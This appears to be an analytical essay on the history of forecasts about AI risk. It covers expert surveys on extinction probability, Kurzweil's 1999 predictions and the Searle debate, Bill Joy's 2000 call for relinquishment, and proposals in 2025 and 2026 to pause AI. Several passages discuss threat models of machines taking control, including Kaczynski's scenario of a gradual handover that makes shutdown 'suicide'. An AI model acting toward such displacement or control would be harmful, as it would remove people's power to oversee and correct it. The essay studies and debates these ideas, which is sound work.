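| Same survey | 661 | Probability that human inability to control advanced AI causes this | Median 10% |
| Same survey | 655 | Probability that future AI advances cause this within 100 years | Median 5% |
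| O'Donovan and colleagues, summer 2024 | 3,718 | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3.4% named existential risk |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, late 2025 | 272 | Probability of catastrophic outcomes from each of 24 AI risks | Above 5% for every risk |
| Forecasting Research Institute, May to June 2026 | Panel size not stated | Probability by 2100 of an AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years | Median 2% if AI progress is slow to 2030, 10% if rapid |

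The medians from 2023 are rough, because the wording of the question evidently affected the answers. Respondents asked about extinction through loss of control of AI gave a median twice as high as those asked about extinction from AI in general, although the first is only one form of the second and so cannot be more likely. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought many questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

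People who already feared AI might also have been more likely to answer the survey. AI Impacts, which ran it, replies in its *FAQ* that the median was still 5 per cent among respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines. This is good evidence that people who were already worried did not produce the result. In November 2026 *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* still used the 2023 answers as its benchmark for researchers' opinion.

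O'Donovan and colleagues present their 3 per cent figure as a corrective to the attention existential risk receives. But a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. AI Impacts also criticises their response rate, which it puts at 4 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for its own survey. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6 per cent because they count everyone who started the questionnaire, including people whose answers they did not analyse.

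The 24 risks in the expert study are a weaker test of Warwick's forecast. According to a summary of the study, *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a financial loss of more than $100 billion within five years was enough to count as catastrophic. A wave of cyberattacks could cause that without any machine taking control.

Many AI researchers would still agree with the committee. In the 2023 survey, 55 per cent of the 671 people asked thought that concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. The typical view also remains far from Warwick's near-certainty that machines will rule. But the typical researcher now gives extinction or something similarly bad a higher probability than anyone would accept for a plane crash, so critics can no longer dismiss the danger by appealing to the majority.

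Colton had mocked the idea of telling children that in their fifties they would be the slaves of robots. A child who was ten in 2000 will be 57 in 2047. The combined forecast in Grace and colleagues' survey gives machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by that year. Respondents who considered whole occupations instead of tasks gave a much later date, 2116. Respondents were more doubtful that capable machines would seek to rule. Of eleven traits that some leading AI systems might have in 2043, taking actions to attain power was the only one that the median respondent rated below an even chance.

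## Ray Kurzweil's The Age of Spiritual Machines, 1999

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil expected people to start with implants in the living brain, keeping it as Warwick wanted, and later to leave it behind, as Moravec wanted, by moving their minds into computers altogether. Kurzweil had invented a reading machine for the blind and sold speech-recognition software. He also had some standing as a forecaster, because in 1990 he had predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and Deep Blue did so in 1997. *'Human' machines*, a review in The Christian Science Monitor, said readers should take his new predictions very seriously.

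### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by about 2020, when parts of a transistor would be only a few atoms thick, so he needed a longer trend to support a forecast as far as 2099. He plotted how many calculations a second $1,000 bought on 49 calculating machines from 1900 to 1998. The number doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the late 1990s. Engineers had used five kinds of hardware in turn: mechanical parts, electrical relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the last of these. Each time one kind reached its limits, another had replaced it, and Kurzweil expected a sixth, probably chips built in three dimensions, to continue the trend.

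He explained the trend by a law he called the law of accelerating returns, which holds that as order grows exponentially, the time between important events gets shorter. By order he meant information that fits a purpose, such as genes that help an animal survive or a design that makes a machine work. Order grows ever faster because people use each improvement to make the next. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, but by the 1990s they were designing new computers on existing ones. In a later essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil describes this as positive feedback. He thought life had evolved the same way, taking billions of years to produce the first cells but only hundreds of thousands to produce *Homo sapiens*, and that technology was continuing the process. He still presented Moore's law as an instance of this wider law in his contribution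 to Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004).

Exponential growth usually stops, as when rabbits newly arrived in Australia multiply until they meet a predator or the limits of their surroundings. Kurzweil argued that evolutionary processes are an exception because they need only two resources, both unlimited: their own growing order and the disorder around them, which supplies new options. This is the weakest step in his argument, because chip makers also need money, energy and skilled engineers, which are limited. The five kinds of hardware are reasonable evidence that a sixth will come, but not that it will come on time.

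The history of evolution adds little support. Anyone who lists the important events of the past knows most about the recent ones, so the gaps between events would appear to shrink towards the present even if the pace of change had been constant. In *The Human Machine Merger*, a talk to computer graphics specialists in July 2000, Kurzweil (2001) answered critics who disputed his dates by saying that the plot looks much the same whether a stage took 10 million years or 40 million. This answers the objection about dates but does not address how the events were chosen.

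In the same talk he said that the rate of progress was doubling every decade, and that the twenty-first century would therefore bring 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He reached this total by applying the rate at the end of each decade to the whole decade. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is about 15,000 years. Both totals depend on a unit of progress that he did not define.

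### A brain for $1,000

Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by counting its connections. He assumed 100 billion neurons, each with about 1,000 connections, and 200 calculations a second at every connection:

10¹¹ × 10³ × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second

Kurzweil estimated that the human brain performs 20 million billion calculations a second, about 200 times Moravec's figure. He called this conservatively high and noted that other estimates were 10 to 1,000 times lower. If computer power doubles every year, using one of the lower estimates would bring forward his date for computers matching the brain by three to ten years.

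Kurzweil wrote that in 1997, $2,000 worth of neural-network chips could perform about 2 billion connection calculations a second. Matching the brain would require chips ten million times faster, or about 23 doublings, which would take until 2020 at one doubling a year. An ordinary personal computer, less suited to this kind of calculation, would take until 2025. He concluded that a $1,000 computer would match the brain's speed and capacity by around 2020, but stressed that it would also need the right software to be intelligent.

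Kurzweil then projected the doubling further. By 2048, $1,000 would buy the computing power of every brain in the United States, and by 2060 that of a trillion brains. To show how quickly doubling produces huge numbers, he retold the legend of the inventor of chess, who asks the emperor of China for one grain of rice on the first square of the board and twice as many on each square after that. After 32 squares the emperor has handed over about 4 billion grains, roughly the crop of one large field. To fill the whole board he would need rice fields covering twice the surface of the Earth. Kurzweil counted about 32 doublings in the speed and capacity of computers since the 1940s, a gain of about 4 billion times, and said that computing was entering the second half of the board. Elsewhere in the chapter he put the gain over half a century, for the same money, at about 100 million times, which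 is only about 27 doublings.

Kurzweil told the story at a San Francisco bookshop in January 1999. In *Re: REVIEW: Kurzweil talk*, a message to the Extropians' email list, Damien Sullivan (1999) worked out from it that one doubling a year until 2050 would make about 50 doublings, multiplying the computer power available for the same cost by 10¹⁵. He thought this was a lot to assume. He also raised the exponentially rising cost of research and chip factories, which nobody had asked about at the talk. If every generation of chips costs more to develop than the last, progress can continue only while sales grow fast enough to pay for it. If computer power doubled every two years instead, the gain by 2050 would be about 33 million times smaller.

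Computer power has grown more slowly than Kurzweil assumed. By Nvidia's figures, the GeForce RTX 5090, the graphics card that matched Moravec's estimate of the brain in 2025, performs about 3,400 trillion operations a second of the less precise kind that neural networks can use. Kurzweil expected 28 doublings in the 28 years after 1997. Compared with his 1997 chips, which cost about the same, the card represents 21 doublings, or 16 if one counts ordinary operations. Even on the higher count, it has about a sixth of the speed he estimated for the brain. Supercomputers came closer to his schedule. He expected them to reach 20 million billion calculations a second around 2010, and China's Tianhe-2 passed that speed in 2013.

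### The forecasts for 2019, 2029 and 2099

Kurzweil described life in each of these years in a separate chapter. In the Turing test, which he used as a milestone, a judge holds typed conversations with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

| Year | Machines | Neural implants | People without implants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | A $4,000 device has the computing power of a brain; people begin to have relationships with automated personalities | Many deaf people use them; only a small percentage of blind people do | No particular disadvantage |
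| 2029 | $1,000 buys the power of 1,000 brains; machines pass the Turing test, though some people dispute it, and create knowledge with little human help | Widely available to improve perception and memory, but unable to download knowledge directly | Some groups campaign against implants |
| 2099 | No clear distinction remains between humans and computers | Ubiquitous among people who still think with neurons | Unable to take a meaningful part in conversations with people who have them |

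The price for 2019 is uncertain even within the book, because the contents page gives $1,000. Kurzweil was bolder about implants outside the book. In *The Web Within Us*, Kurzweil (1999) wrote that implants would not be just for people with disabilities in the 2020s, and he told The Christian Science Monitor that most people would have them in that decade.

He also follows a fictional reader, Molly, through the century. By 2099 she exists as software, and she tells Kurzweil, still in 1999, that anyone doing serious work has to be "on the other side". When he asks her to explain a point about personal identity, she replies that he wouldn't understand. Special laws protect people who still rely mostly on their original brains. These people depend on the goodwill of far more powerful minds, but Kurzweil treats their situation lightly and does not explain why those minds would keep the laws in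 force.

### Joining the machines

Kurzweil fully accepted the enhancement argument's premise about power. He wrote that the more technologically advanced civilisation "always wins", citing the fates of the Neanderthals and the indigenous peoples of the Americas. When his reader asked whether people would become slaves to the machines, as Warwick had predicted, he answered that people would have no value as slaves. This is less reassuring than he seems to have intended, because it gives the machines no reason to keep people around.

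Kurzweil did not think anyone could stop the machines from coming. In *The Story of the 21st Century*, an interview for *Technology Review* (Zacks, 2000), he said that people would have to repeal economic competition and capitalism to do so. In the book, the reader concludes that if people can't beat the machines they will have to join them, and Kurzweil replies, "That's exactly what we're going to do."

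Vinge and Warwick wanted people to keep up with machines that remained rivals, and Moravec expected most people to retire. In Kurzweil's version, people eventually become the machines, so no rival remains. In *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (Scientific American, 2008), he asks how a human brain enhanced a millionfold by implants would differ from an artificial mind that engineers had modelled on the brain and then expanded. If there is no difference, people lose nothing when machines surpass unenhanced humans.

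But a brain enhanced a millionfold does only about a millionth of its thinking with neurons. The added part, and what its designers built into it, would therefore mostly determine whether the combined mind still wants what the person wanted. Designers would still face Good's problem of giving machines the right aims, and a mistake could now change the person's own aims.

Kurzweil's dates raise a further difficulty. He expected machines to reach human intelligence in the 2020s and then to "roar past it". But the implants he predicted for 2029 could not download knowledge, and he did not expect a growing trend towards moving whole minds into computers until the second half of the century. For several decades, people would live alongside separate, more intelligent machines. He thought this would be safe because designers would have made the machines subservient from the start, which was Good's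 answer of 1959. But merging with the machines would come too late to protect people if this failed, and would be unnecessary for safety if it had already worked for thirty years.

### The exchange with John Searle

The philosopher John Searle reviewed the book in The New York Review of Books on 8 April 1999. He assumed, for the sake of argument, that computers would be able to do everything Kurzweil predicted, but he objected that Kurzweil had confused simulating a mind with duplicating one. A perfect computer simulation of a stomach would not digest a pizza, and Searle saw no more reason to think that a simulation of a brain would be conscious.

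Searle relied on his Chinese Room argument of 1980. In this thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book. People outside pass him questions written in Chinese, and he looks up the symbols and passes back the ones the rules prescribe. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands neither the questions nor the answers. A computer running a program also only handles symbols according to rules, so Searle concluded that running a program cannot by itself produce understanding. For the review he invented a chess version, in which a man who has never learned the game follows a rule book and wins without knowing that he is playing.

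Kurzweil's reply appeared in The New York Review of Books on 20 May. He wrote that he meant a third possibility, a "functionally equivalent re-creation" of the brain. He pointed out that a properly designed artificial stomach would digest the pizza, and that implants already did the work of damaged parts of the nervous system in deaf people and people with Parkinson's disease. He argued that the man in the Chinese Room was only a small part of the system. The understanding lay in the whole pattern of the program and the notes the man would have to make, just as Kurzweil understood English although none of his neurons did.

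Searle answered that "functionally equivalent" was ambiguous. His pocket calculator could produce the same answers he did, but without conscious thought, and he said Kurzweil had not shown that a copied brain would have conscious thought either. He also thought that the Chinese room as a whole had no better way than the man inside it of getting from symbols to their meanings. He accepted that materials other than neurons might produce consciousness if they had the same causal powers as the brain, but running the right program would not guarantee those powers.

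Moravec (1999) sided with Kurzweil in *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil*. He estimated that a person following the rules by hand would need about 50,000 years and billions of notes to produce one second of intelligent conversation. He argued that Searle was looking for the understanding in the man's head, when it was in the changing pattern of symbols on the notes. He also proposed that inner experience comes from a mind attributing to itself the kinds of beliefs and feelings it attributes to others. On this account, a machine with the same ability would have an inner life in its own eyes.

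Moravec's figure of 50,000 years is a good reason to distrust our intuitions about the room, since nobody can picture such a system, but it doesn't show that the system understands anything. Moravec's account of inner experience also needs more detail, because Searle had already observed that anyone can program a computer to print "I am conscious". Kurzweil's artificial stomach supports Searle's argument, since it would digest food by chemistry and not by running a program. But in his answer about the whole room, Searle mostly repeats the premise his opponents denied, that symbols alone cannot produce meaning.

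### Unconscious rivals

The comparison with digestion does not hold for work whose product is information. Simulating a stomach doesn't digest any food, but a simulated calculation still gives the right sum, and a simulated chess player makes real moves. The man in Searle's chess room wins even though he does not know that he is playing. A machine that experienced nothing could likewise take over people's work, run companies or win a war.

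Searle's argument has no bearing on whether machines threaten people. Even if a machine without experience would have no desires, it could still get in people's way if it had a target to pursue. A chess program, for example, defends its king without wanting anything, because its programmers gave it a way of scoring positions.

The escape that Kurzweil promised depends on whether running a program is enough for consciousness. If it is not, people who upload themselves die and leave behind convincing imitations, even if the imitations have all their memories and no original survives to dispute their identity. Kurzweil himself wrote that whether the new beings were really conscious would not affect their behaviour, so nobody could find out by watching the first volunteers. He told The Christian Science Monitor that society would settle the matter politically. Politics can decide whether an uploaded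 mind may vote or own property, but it cannot determine whether that mind feels anything.

Searle's objection is weaker against implants, because the person's own brain keeps working. But whether he is right matters more as an implant does more of the person's thinking.

Kurzweil also had doubts about uploading, but for a different reason. He imagined a copy coming to him in the morning with the good news that nobody needed his old brain and body any more. He told Zacks that he "might see some flaw in that philosophical perspective", and that he had not yet worked out how a person would make the transition.

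### The forecasts in late 2026

Kurzweil's forecasts for machines have stayed much closer to schedule than his forecasts for people. He predicted that by 2029 computers would have read all available literature and would be creating new knowledge with little human help. By late 2026, AI companies had trained language models on a large part of what people have published. The best models often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades. Models have also passed short versions of the Turing test. Kurzweil's date for machines with human-level intelligence is still three years away, but it no longer looks too early, at least for work done on a computer.

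Kurzweil was too optimistic about machines in the physical world. He expected reliable household robots everywhere and automated driving systems on nearly all roads by 2019, but neither existed even in 2026. He also thought that by 2019 keyboards would be rare and people would routinely wear displays in their glasses or contact lenses. He predicted relationships with automated personalities for the same year, and these became common a few years later with the chatbots of the 2020s.

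The forecast for implants has failed so far. Surgeons implant devices to treat deafness, tremor and paralysis, but by late 2026 practically nobody had an implant to improve a healthy person's memory or reasoning. Kurzweil also told The Christian Science Monitor that scanning an entire human brain would become possible between 2020 and 2025, but the MICrONS map of 2025 covered only a cubic millimetre of a mouse's brain.

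Kurzweil expected implants and brain scans to improve at the pace of computers because they contain computers. The chip in an implant does improve at that pace, but surgery, healing and safety trials do not become twice as fast every year or two. A company can copy a better program to a million machines overnight, whereas every new implant requires an operation. Kurzweil gave this ease of copying as a reason why machines would far surpass human intelligence once they had reached it, but it is also a reason to expect human enhancement to fall behind.

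Developers arrived at the software by a different route from the one Kurzweil emphasised. In his reply to Searle, he said his primary thesis was that engineers would learn to organise computer power by reverse engineering the brain, examining it in microscopic detail and re-creating its methods. The makers of language models used networks loosely inspired by neurons, but they trained them on text instead of copying the brain's design. Kurzweil's plan also included having machines read the world's literature, which turned out to matter more than the brain scans.

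Kurzweil expected the line between people and machines to blur partly because so many machines would be copies or extensions of human brains. The models of 2026 have learned a great deal from human writing, but they are not copies of anyone's mind, and nobody knows how to move a mind into one. This makes the merger he predicted harder to achieve.

### Kurzweil's position since 2024

In 2024 Kurzweil, by then a researcher at Google, published *The Singularity Is Nearer*. According to the publisher, he first predicted in his earlier books that computers would reach human-level intelligence by 2029. He still expects people to link their brains to computers for extra processing power, according to *We Are the Borg*, a review of the book in The American Scholar. As evidence that this is possible, he points to implants that can partly replace the hippocampus, a brain region essential to memory.

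Kurzweil's tone about the risks has become more serious. In 1999 he called the emergence of superior machines inevitable and promised a road "paved with gold", though he acknowledged that a catastrophe could wipe out the process. In the passage that The American Scholar quotes, he writes that by 2045 people will transform life on Earth for the better if they can meet the scientific, ethical, social and political challenges. If they fail, "our very survival is in question". This substantially qualifies his earlier view, because politics and ethics matter much less if people and machines are bound to merge anyway.

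*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of Kurzweil's ideas, quotes him as saying that enhanced people will be funnier, sexier and better at music. It also records his forecasts about ageing. In 2009 he claimed that by 2024 technology would be able to restore him to a biological age of 40, which did not happen. At the South by Southwest festival in 2024 he predicted that by 2029 medicine would give diligent people back a full year of life for every year that passed. In 2000 he had told Zacks to expect gains of at least that size within ten years. His date for longer life has therefore slipped by about 19 years, although he has kept 2029 as his date for human-level machines.

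## Bill Joy's case for giving up the technologies, 2000

Bill Joy believed most of what Kurzweil and Moravec predicted, and it frightened him. He had co-founded the computer maker Sun Microsystems, was its chief scientist, and had written a widely used version of the Unix operating system, so he was hard to dismiss as an enemy of technology. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, the April cover story of *Wired*, Joy (2000) accepted that intelligent robots might be possible by 2030, but he did not think people could save themselves by merging with the machines. He wanted scientists to stop developing the most dangerous technologies.

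### The hotel bar and the Unabomber

Joy dated his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he and Kurzweil both spoke at a technology conference. He was in the hotel bar with John Searle when Kurzweil joined them, and the other two resumed an argument from a panel. Kurzweil said that people would become robots or fuse with them. Searle answered that this couldn't happen, because robots couldn't be conscious. Joy had always thought of such robots as science fiction. Kurzweil gave him part of the unpublished *Age of Spiritual Machines*. After reading it, Joy felt sure that Kurzweil was understating the dangers.

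The passage that troubled Joy most describes two possible outcomes if machines can do everything better than people. In the first, people let machines make more and more decisions because the results are better, until the system becomes too complex for people to run. This happens without people deliberately handing over power or machines seizing it, but turning the machines off would then "amount to suicide". In the second, a small elite keeps control of the machines and no longer needs anyone else's work. The elite may exterminate everyone else, let them die out or keep them contented, like domestic animals.

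Kurzweil's readers learned only on the next page that the author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people over 17 years and seriously injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane but saw some merit in his reasoning.

The argument for the first outcome is stronger than Warwick's similar warning of 1997, because it assumes only that machines make better decisions than we do, not that they want anything. The implants Warwick wanted would only have made people more dependent on machines.

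Joy found support for Kaczynski's argument in Moravec's *Robot*. Moravec compared people to South America's marsupials, which northern mammals almost entirely displaced within a few thousand years after the isthmus of Panama joined the continents. He argued that in a completely free market, robot industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could not afford to live. Joy asked Danny Hillis, a supercomputer designer, what he thought of merging with robots. Hillis said that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. He may have been right, but people would also get used to the gradual loss of control that Kaczynski described.

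### The danger of self-replication

Joy grouped genetics, nanotechnology and robotics together because their products, unlike a bomb, might copy themselves. If each copy made another every hour, a single replicator would become about a trillion in 40 hours, given enough room and raw material. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, but Joy thought that knowledge alone would be enough for the new technologies. A small group, or one person, could then release an engineered plague or microscopic machines that consumed the living world.

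Robots fit this pattern least well, because a robot needs chips, motors and factories to copy itself, while a virus finds what it needs inside its host. Joy still wrote that it was "only a small step" from one intelligent robot to a robot species. He paid less attention to software, which is much easier to copy, and wrote that replication in a computer network could at worst disable machines or take down the network. That was true of computer viruses in 2000, but copies of an intelligent program could do more than that.

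Joy's date of 2030 depended on his forecast for hardware. Until 1999 he had expected Moore's law to last only until about 2010. Then a physicist told him that circuits made of individual molecules had become practical, and he now expected the trend to continue for another 30 years, making computers a million times as powerful by 2030. Molecular circuits did not replace silicon, but chip makers kept improving their products in other ways. Joy also thought that assemblers, machines that build things molecule by molecule, were likely within 20 years, but nobody had built one by 2026.

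### Why merging was no escape

Joy doubted that people who downloaded their minds into machines would still be "ourselves or even human". He expected a robot's existence to be unlike a human one in any sense we understand, and he denied Moravec's claim that the robots would be our children. He offered little philosophical argument for this, but he had spent his career trying to make software reliable, without much success, and had concluded that engineers overestimate their ability to design things. In an uploaded person, a software fault could alter a memory or a motive, and the person might not be able to tell.

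Joy also argued that genetic enhancement would threaten the idea of equality on which democracy rests if people used it to re-engineer themselves into separate and unequal species. He questioned the goal of near-immortality too, and preferred a society built on concern for others.

Enhancement needed the same technologies that Joy feared. Parents could not improve their children's genes without genetic engineering, and Minsky's plan to replace the parts of the brain relied on nanotechnology. A broad ban would therefore have stopped both the machines and the proposed defence against them.

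### What relinquishment would require

Joy rejected two other responses to the dangers. Colonising space would leave most people behind, and the dangers might follow those who left. Drexler had proposed a defensive shield of nanomachines, a kind of immune system for the living world, but Joy feared that it might attack the life it was meant to protect. He saw relinquishment as the only realistic choice. He defined it as limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

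Inspectors would have to check companies, laboratories and activity on computer networks. Firms would have to reveal trade secrets, presumably in return for new legal protection, and everyone would lose some privacy. Scientists would adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and report violations, even at great personal sacrifice. Joy did not specify which research would have to end, so nobody could work out what people would have to give up under his proposal or whether it would be enough.

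Joy's main precedent was the United States' decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries, which led to an international convention in 1972. That convention is a poor model for enforcement because it has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme after signing it. The 1993 chemical weapons convention, which Joy also cited, is a better model because it provides for inspectors. But both treaties ban weapons, which few people want to buy, and Joy recognised that it would be much harder to restrict technologies that companies were developing for profit.

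### The essay in the press

Newspapers covered the essay immediately. Markoff (2000) reported on it on 13 March, the day the magazine went on sale, and observed that such warnings had usually come from social critics or scientists outside the mainstream. Nathan Myhrvold, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told him that people had been making apocalyptic predictions for as long as there had been technology. The Globe and Mail's headline the next day, *Technology close to being out of control, respected Silicon Valley figure writes* (2000), relied on Joy's standing as much as on his argument. According to Wired's *Rants & Raves* (2000), The Times of London reported that people were comparing the essay to Einstein's 1939 letter warning President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb.

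*Wired* printed replies from 85 readers in July. In *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000), a member of the Extropians' list was disappointed that most of the replies favoured Joy, having expected the magazine's readers to attack him. *Wired* chose which letters about its own cover story to print, so they are weak evidence of public opinion. Still, they included support from two Nobel laureates, and a doctors' group in Los Angeles gave Joy an award.

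Some readers disputed the forecast. Davies, in *Letters to the Editor*, pointed out that much of the latest AI research did not use the full power of existing computers, and thought that a poor understanding of intelligence held the field back more than a lack of computing power did. The historian George Dyson wrote that machines were incorporating people into a larger machine, not replacing them. Others attacked Joy himself. The subtitle of Postrel's *Joy, to the World* calls the essay "a techno-celebrity's childish manifesto".

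Joy's own industry was mostly unmoved. He told Chaudhry (2000), in *Valley to Bill Joy*, that "there has not been a broad outpouring of concern within the industry." Moravec said in the same article that people would turn into robots and that this was "both inevitable and desirable". Joy replied that people did not have to base their moral choices on Darwinism.

### The Stanford symposium

On 1 April 2000 Joy faced Kurzweil and Moravec at Stanford University, in a public symposium that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had organised on the question "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?". The announcement raised the question of whether our children or grandchildren would be the last generation to experience "the human condition". Douglas Engelbart, who had worked since the 1960s on using computers to raise people's collective abilities, forwarded it to colleagues and added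 his own question: "Are we going to get collectively capable enough, soon enough?" (Engelbart, 2000, *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special*).

The fourth main speaker was John Holland, the inventor of genetic algorithms, which improve programs by a process modelled on evolution. The panelists were the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, Kevin Kelly of *Wired*, the radio astronomer Frank Drake and the computer scientist John Koza. Ceptual Institute's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000) put the crowd at 700 to 800. Mike Linksvayer reported to the Extropians' list that Hofstadter had invited nobody who thought intelligence required a biological brain. The speakers therefore assumed that it did not, which much of the public would have disputed.

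Linksvayer reported that the speakers disagreed about two things. One was how soon machines would match people. Kurzweil and Moravec expected this within decades. Holland compared machine intelligence to fusion power, on which governments had spent billions without a good enough theory. Koza estimated that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is ten times Moravec's figure and a twentieth of Kurzweil's. According to notes in Ceptual Institute's *Robo-Souls* (2000), his own programs had needed as much computation as a brain does in one to three seconds to evolve a single result comparable to a person's. Koza concluded that evolving a whole mind would take vastly more. Linksvayer was not convinced, because once a program has learned a skill, anyone can copy the program.

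The other disagreement was about relinquishment. Joy supported it, with some backing from Koza, while Merkle, Moravec and Kurzweil opposed it. Merkle argued that people cannot judge a technology without studying it, that "bad guys" would get it anyway, and that it could save lives. He wanted research to find out whether each technology favoured attackers or defenders. Joy asked him which side biological weapons favoured. According to Slashdot's *Summary Of Symposium On Spiritual Machines*, Merkle replied, "I'm not sure." His case depended on the answer, because publishing more research could make everyone less safe if such weapons favour attackers.

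Kurzweil mocked Joy with an invented press release in which Joy gave up all work on software and hardware. Half an hour later, Kurzweil conceded that going full speed ahead with everything was probably naive.

Moravec presented enhancement as a defence against disease as well as against machines. In his talk, transcribed in organism.earth's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100*, he said that the chance of stopping the technologies was "essentially zero". He argued that if someone released an engineered disease, a thousand times as many people would work on a cure as had created it. People could also escape such diseases by uploading themselves, because they would no longer be biological. But uploading was probably decades away, and Joy was worried about diseases that someone might make much sooner.

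Kelly answered the symposium's question with a firm no. In *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, on The Technium, he argued that new species usually find new niches and seldom replace existing species. He expected people to redefine themselves rather than disappear. He pointed out that a calculator is already better than anyone at arithmetic and nobody feels threatened by it. But unlike a calculator, which does only one thing, a machine that could learn any job would not have to stay in its own niche.

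### Kurzweil's narrower limits

Kurzweil agreed with Joy about what was possible and often defended him against sceptics. In his written reply, *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000), he asked how much technology people should give up. Kaczynski wanted to abandon all of it, and Joy, as Kurzweil read him, wanted to abandon whole fields. Kurzweil thought even this went too far. He argued that governments could not cancel nanotechnology like a single project, because it came from engineers in every industry making things smaller. He also argued that a ban would deprive sick people of treatments and drive research underground, where terrorists might gain a monopoly on deadly expertise.

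He favoured "fine-grained" relinquishment of particular designs. Engineers would not build machines that could replicate in a natural environment, and any replicator would have to get its instructions from a secure central server instead of carrying them itself. When Merkle described this second safeguard at Stanford, Linksvayer had already noticed that a machine that accepts instructions from outside can also receive bad ones.

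Kurzweil found the record of computer viruses reassuring. He estimated that they did less than 0.1 per cent as much harm as computers and networks did good, and he expected a much stronger response to anything deadlier. But programmers improve their defences after each attack, and a plague that killed most people might leave the survivors no chance to do the same. The limits Kurzweil proposed also covered only replicators. He mentioned that people might not be able to rely on superintelligent robots to stay friendly, but he proposed no limit on building them.

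Max More objected mainly to enforcement. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, he called relinquishment a "utopian fantasy" because six billion people would never all go along with it, and said coercion would turn it into a "frightening dystopia". Kurzweil's alternative also involved coercion, since it included regulators and computer-assisted police surveillance.

### Brown and Duguid on society

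John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, thought that Joy had left people out. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) recalled that futurists in the 1950s had promised a nuclear power plant in every home, but protesters, regulators and treaties drastically slowed nuclear power. Genetically modified crops had also seemed unstoppable until consumers boycotted them. Brown and Duguid argued that Joy saw "no brakes" because he looked only at the technology and overlooked the governments, courts and social movements that could slow it.

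In their longer version, *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), Brown and Duguid compare Joy with the economist Thomas Malthus. Around 1800, Malthus calculated that unchecked population would grow 256-fold in two centuries, but food production only nine-fold. Population actually grew about six-fold, and farming kept pace. Fear of overpopulation meanwhile helped justify harsh laws against the poor. Brown and Duguid also point out that a replicator depends on its surroundings, which people can change, as they did when they introduced sanitation.

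Brown and Duguid's history is sound, but it partly supports Joy. Nuclear power was restrained because people believed the warnings and demanded limits, including treaties of the kind he wanted. Brown and Duguid acknowledged that a warning can help to prevent the future it describes. Their criticism that Joy gave little thought to how society should respond is fair, because he relied heavily on the consciences of individual scientists.

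Their argument about robots was less successful. They dismissed the danger largely because machines could not learn in any significant way or handle ordinary language. They also cited a poll at a robotics conference in 2000, where experts rated the chance that robots would eventually displace human beings at zero out of five. Machines have since learned to do both, so this reason for dismissing the danger no longer holds. Their argument about institutions still stands, although institutions need time to act.

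### Lanier on software

Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, objected to the forecast that Joy shared with Kurzweil. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) agreed that hardware was improving exponentially, but called the state of software the "Great Shame" of computer science. Ten years earlier, his laptop had taken about an hour to index its files for searching. His new laptop was far faster, but had to run all night to do the same job.

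Lanier gave several reasons. When a problem doubles in size, the work needed to solve it often more than doubles. Disks had grown faster than the connections to them, creating bottlenecks. Large programs also accumulate old code that nobody dares to replace, and a small fault can bring down the whole system. Lanier did not know whether these problems came from human error or from the nature of software. He thought this was the most important question about the future of mankind if the forecasts were at all credible. If hardware improved and software did not, he expected "a planet of helpdesks", with almost everyone employed to keep the computers running.

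Kurzweil had claimed at Stanford that something like Moore's law applied to software too, but when Holland asked him why, he mentioned only better programming tools. Lanier's argument was stronger in 2000, but AI developers later avoided the problem by training neural networks, which do improve with more computing power. Lanier had doubted that a growing neural network would ever gain enough insight to rewrite its own operating system. By 2026 trained models were writing large programs, though they still made mistakes.

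### Calls to halt or slow AI in 2025 and 2026

Most successors to Joy's proposal are about AI alone. In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called for an international ban in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A month later the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed legislation that November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

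| Proposal | What it would forbid |
|---|---|
| Joy, 2000 | Research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics that is too dangerous; he did not specify which |
| Kurzweil, 2000 | Machines that can replicate in nature, and replicators that carry their own instructions |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Owning more than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring; publishing research that makes AI more powerful or efficient |
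| *Statement on Superintelligence*, 2025 | Developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support |
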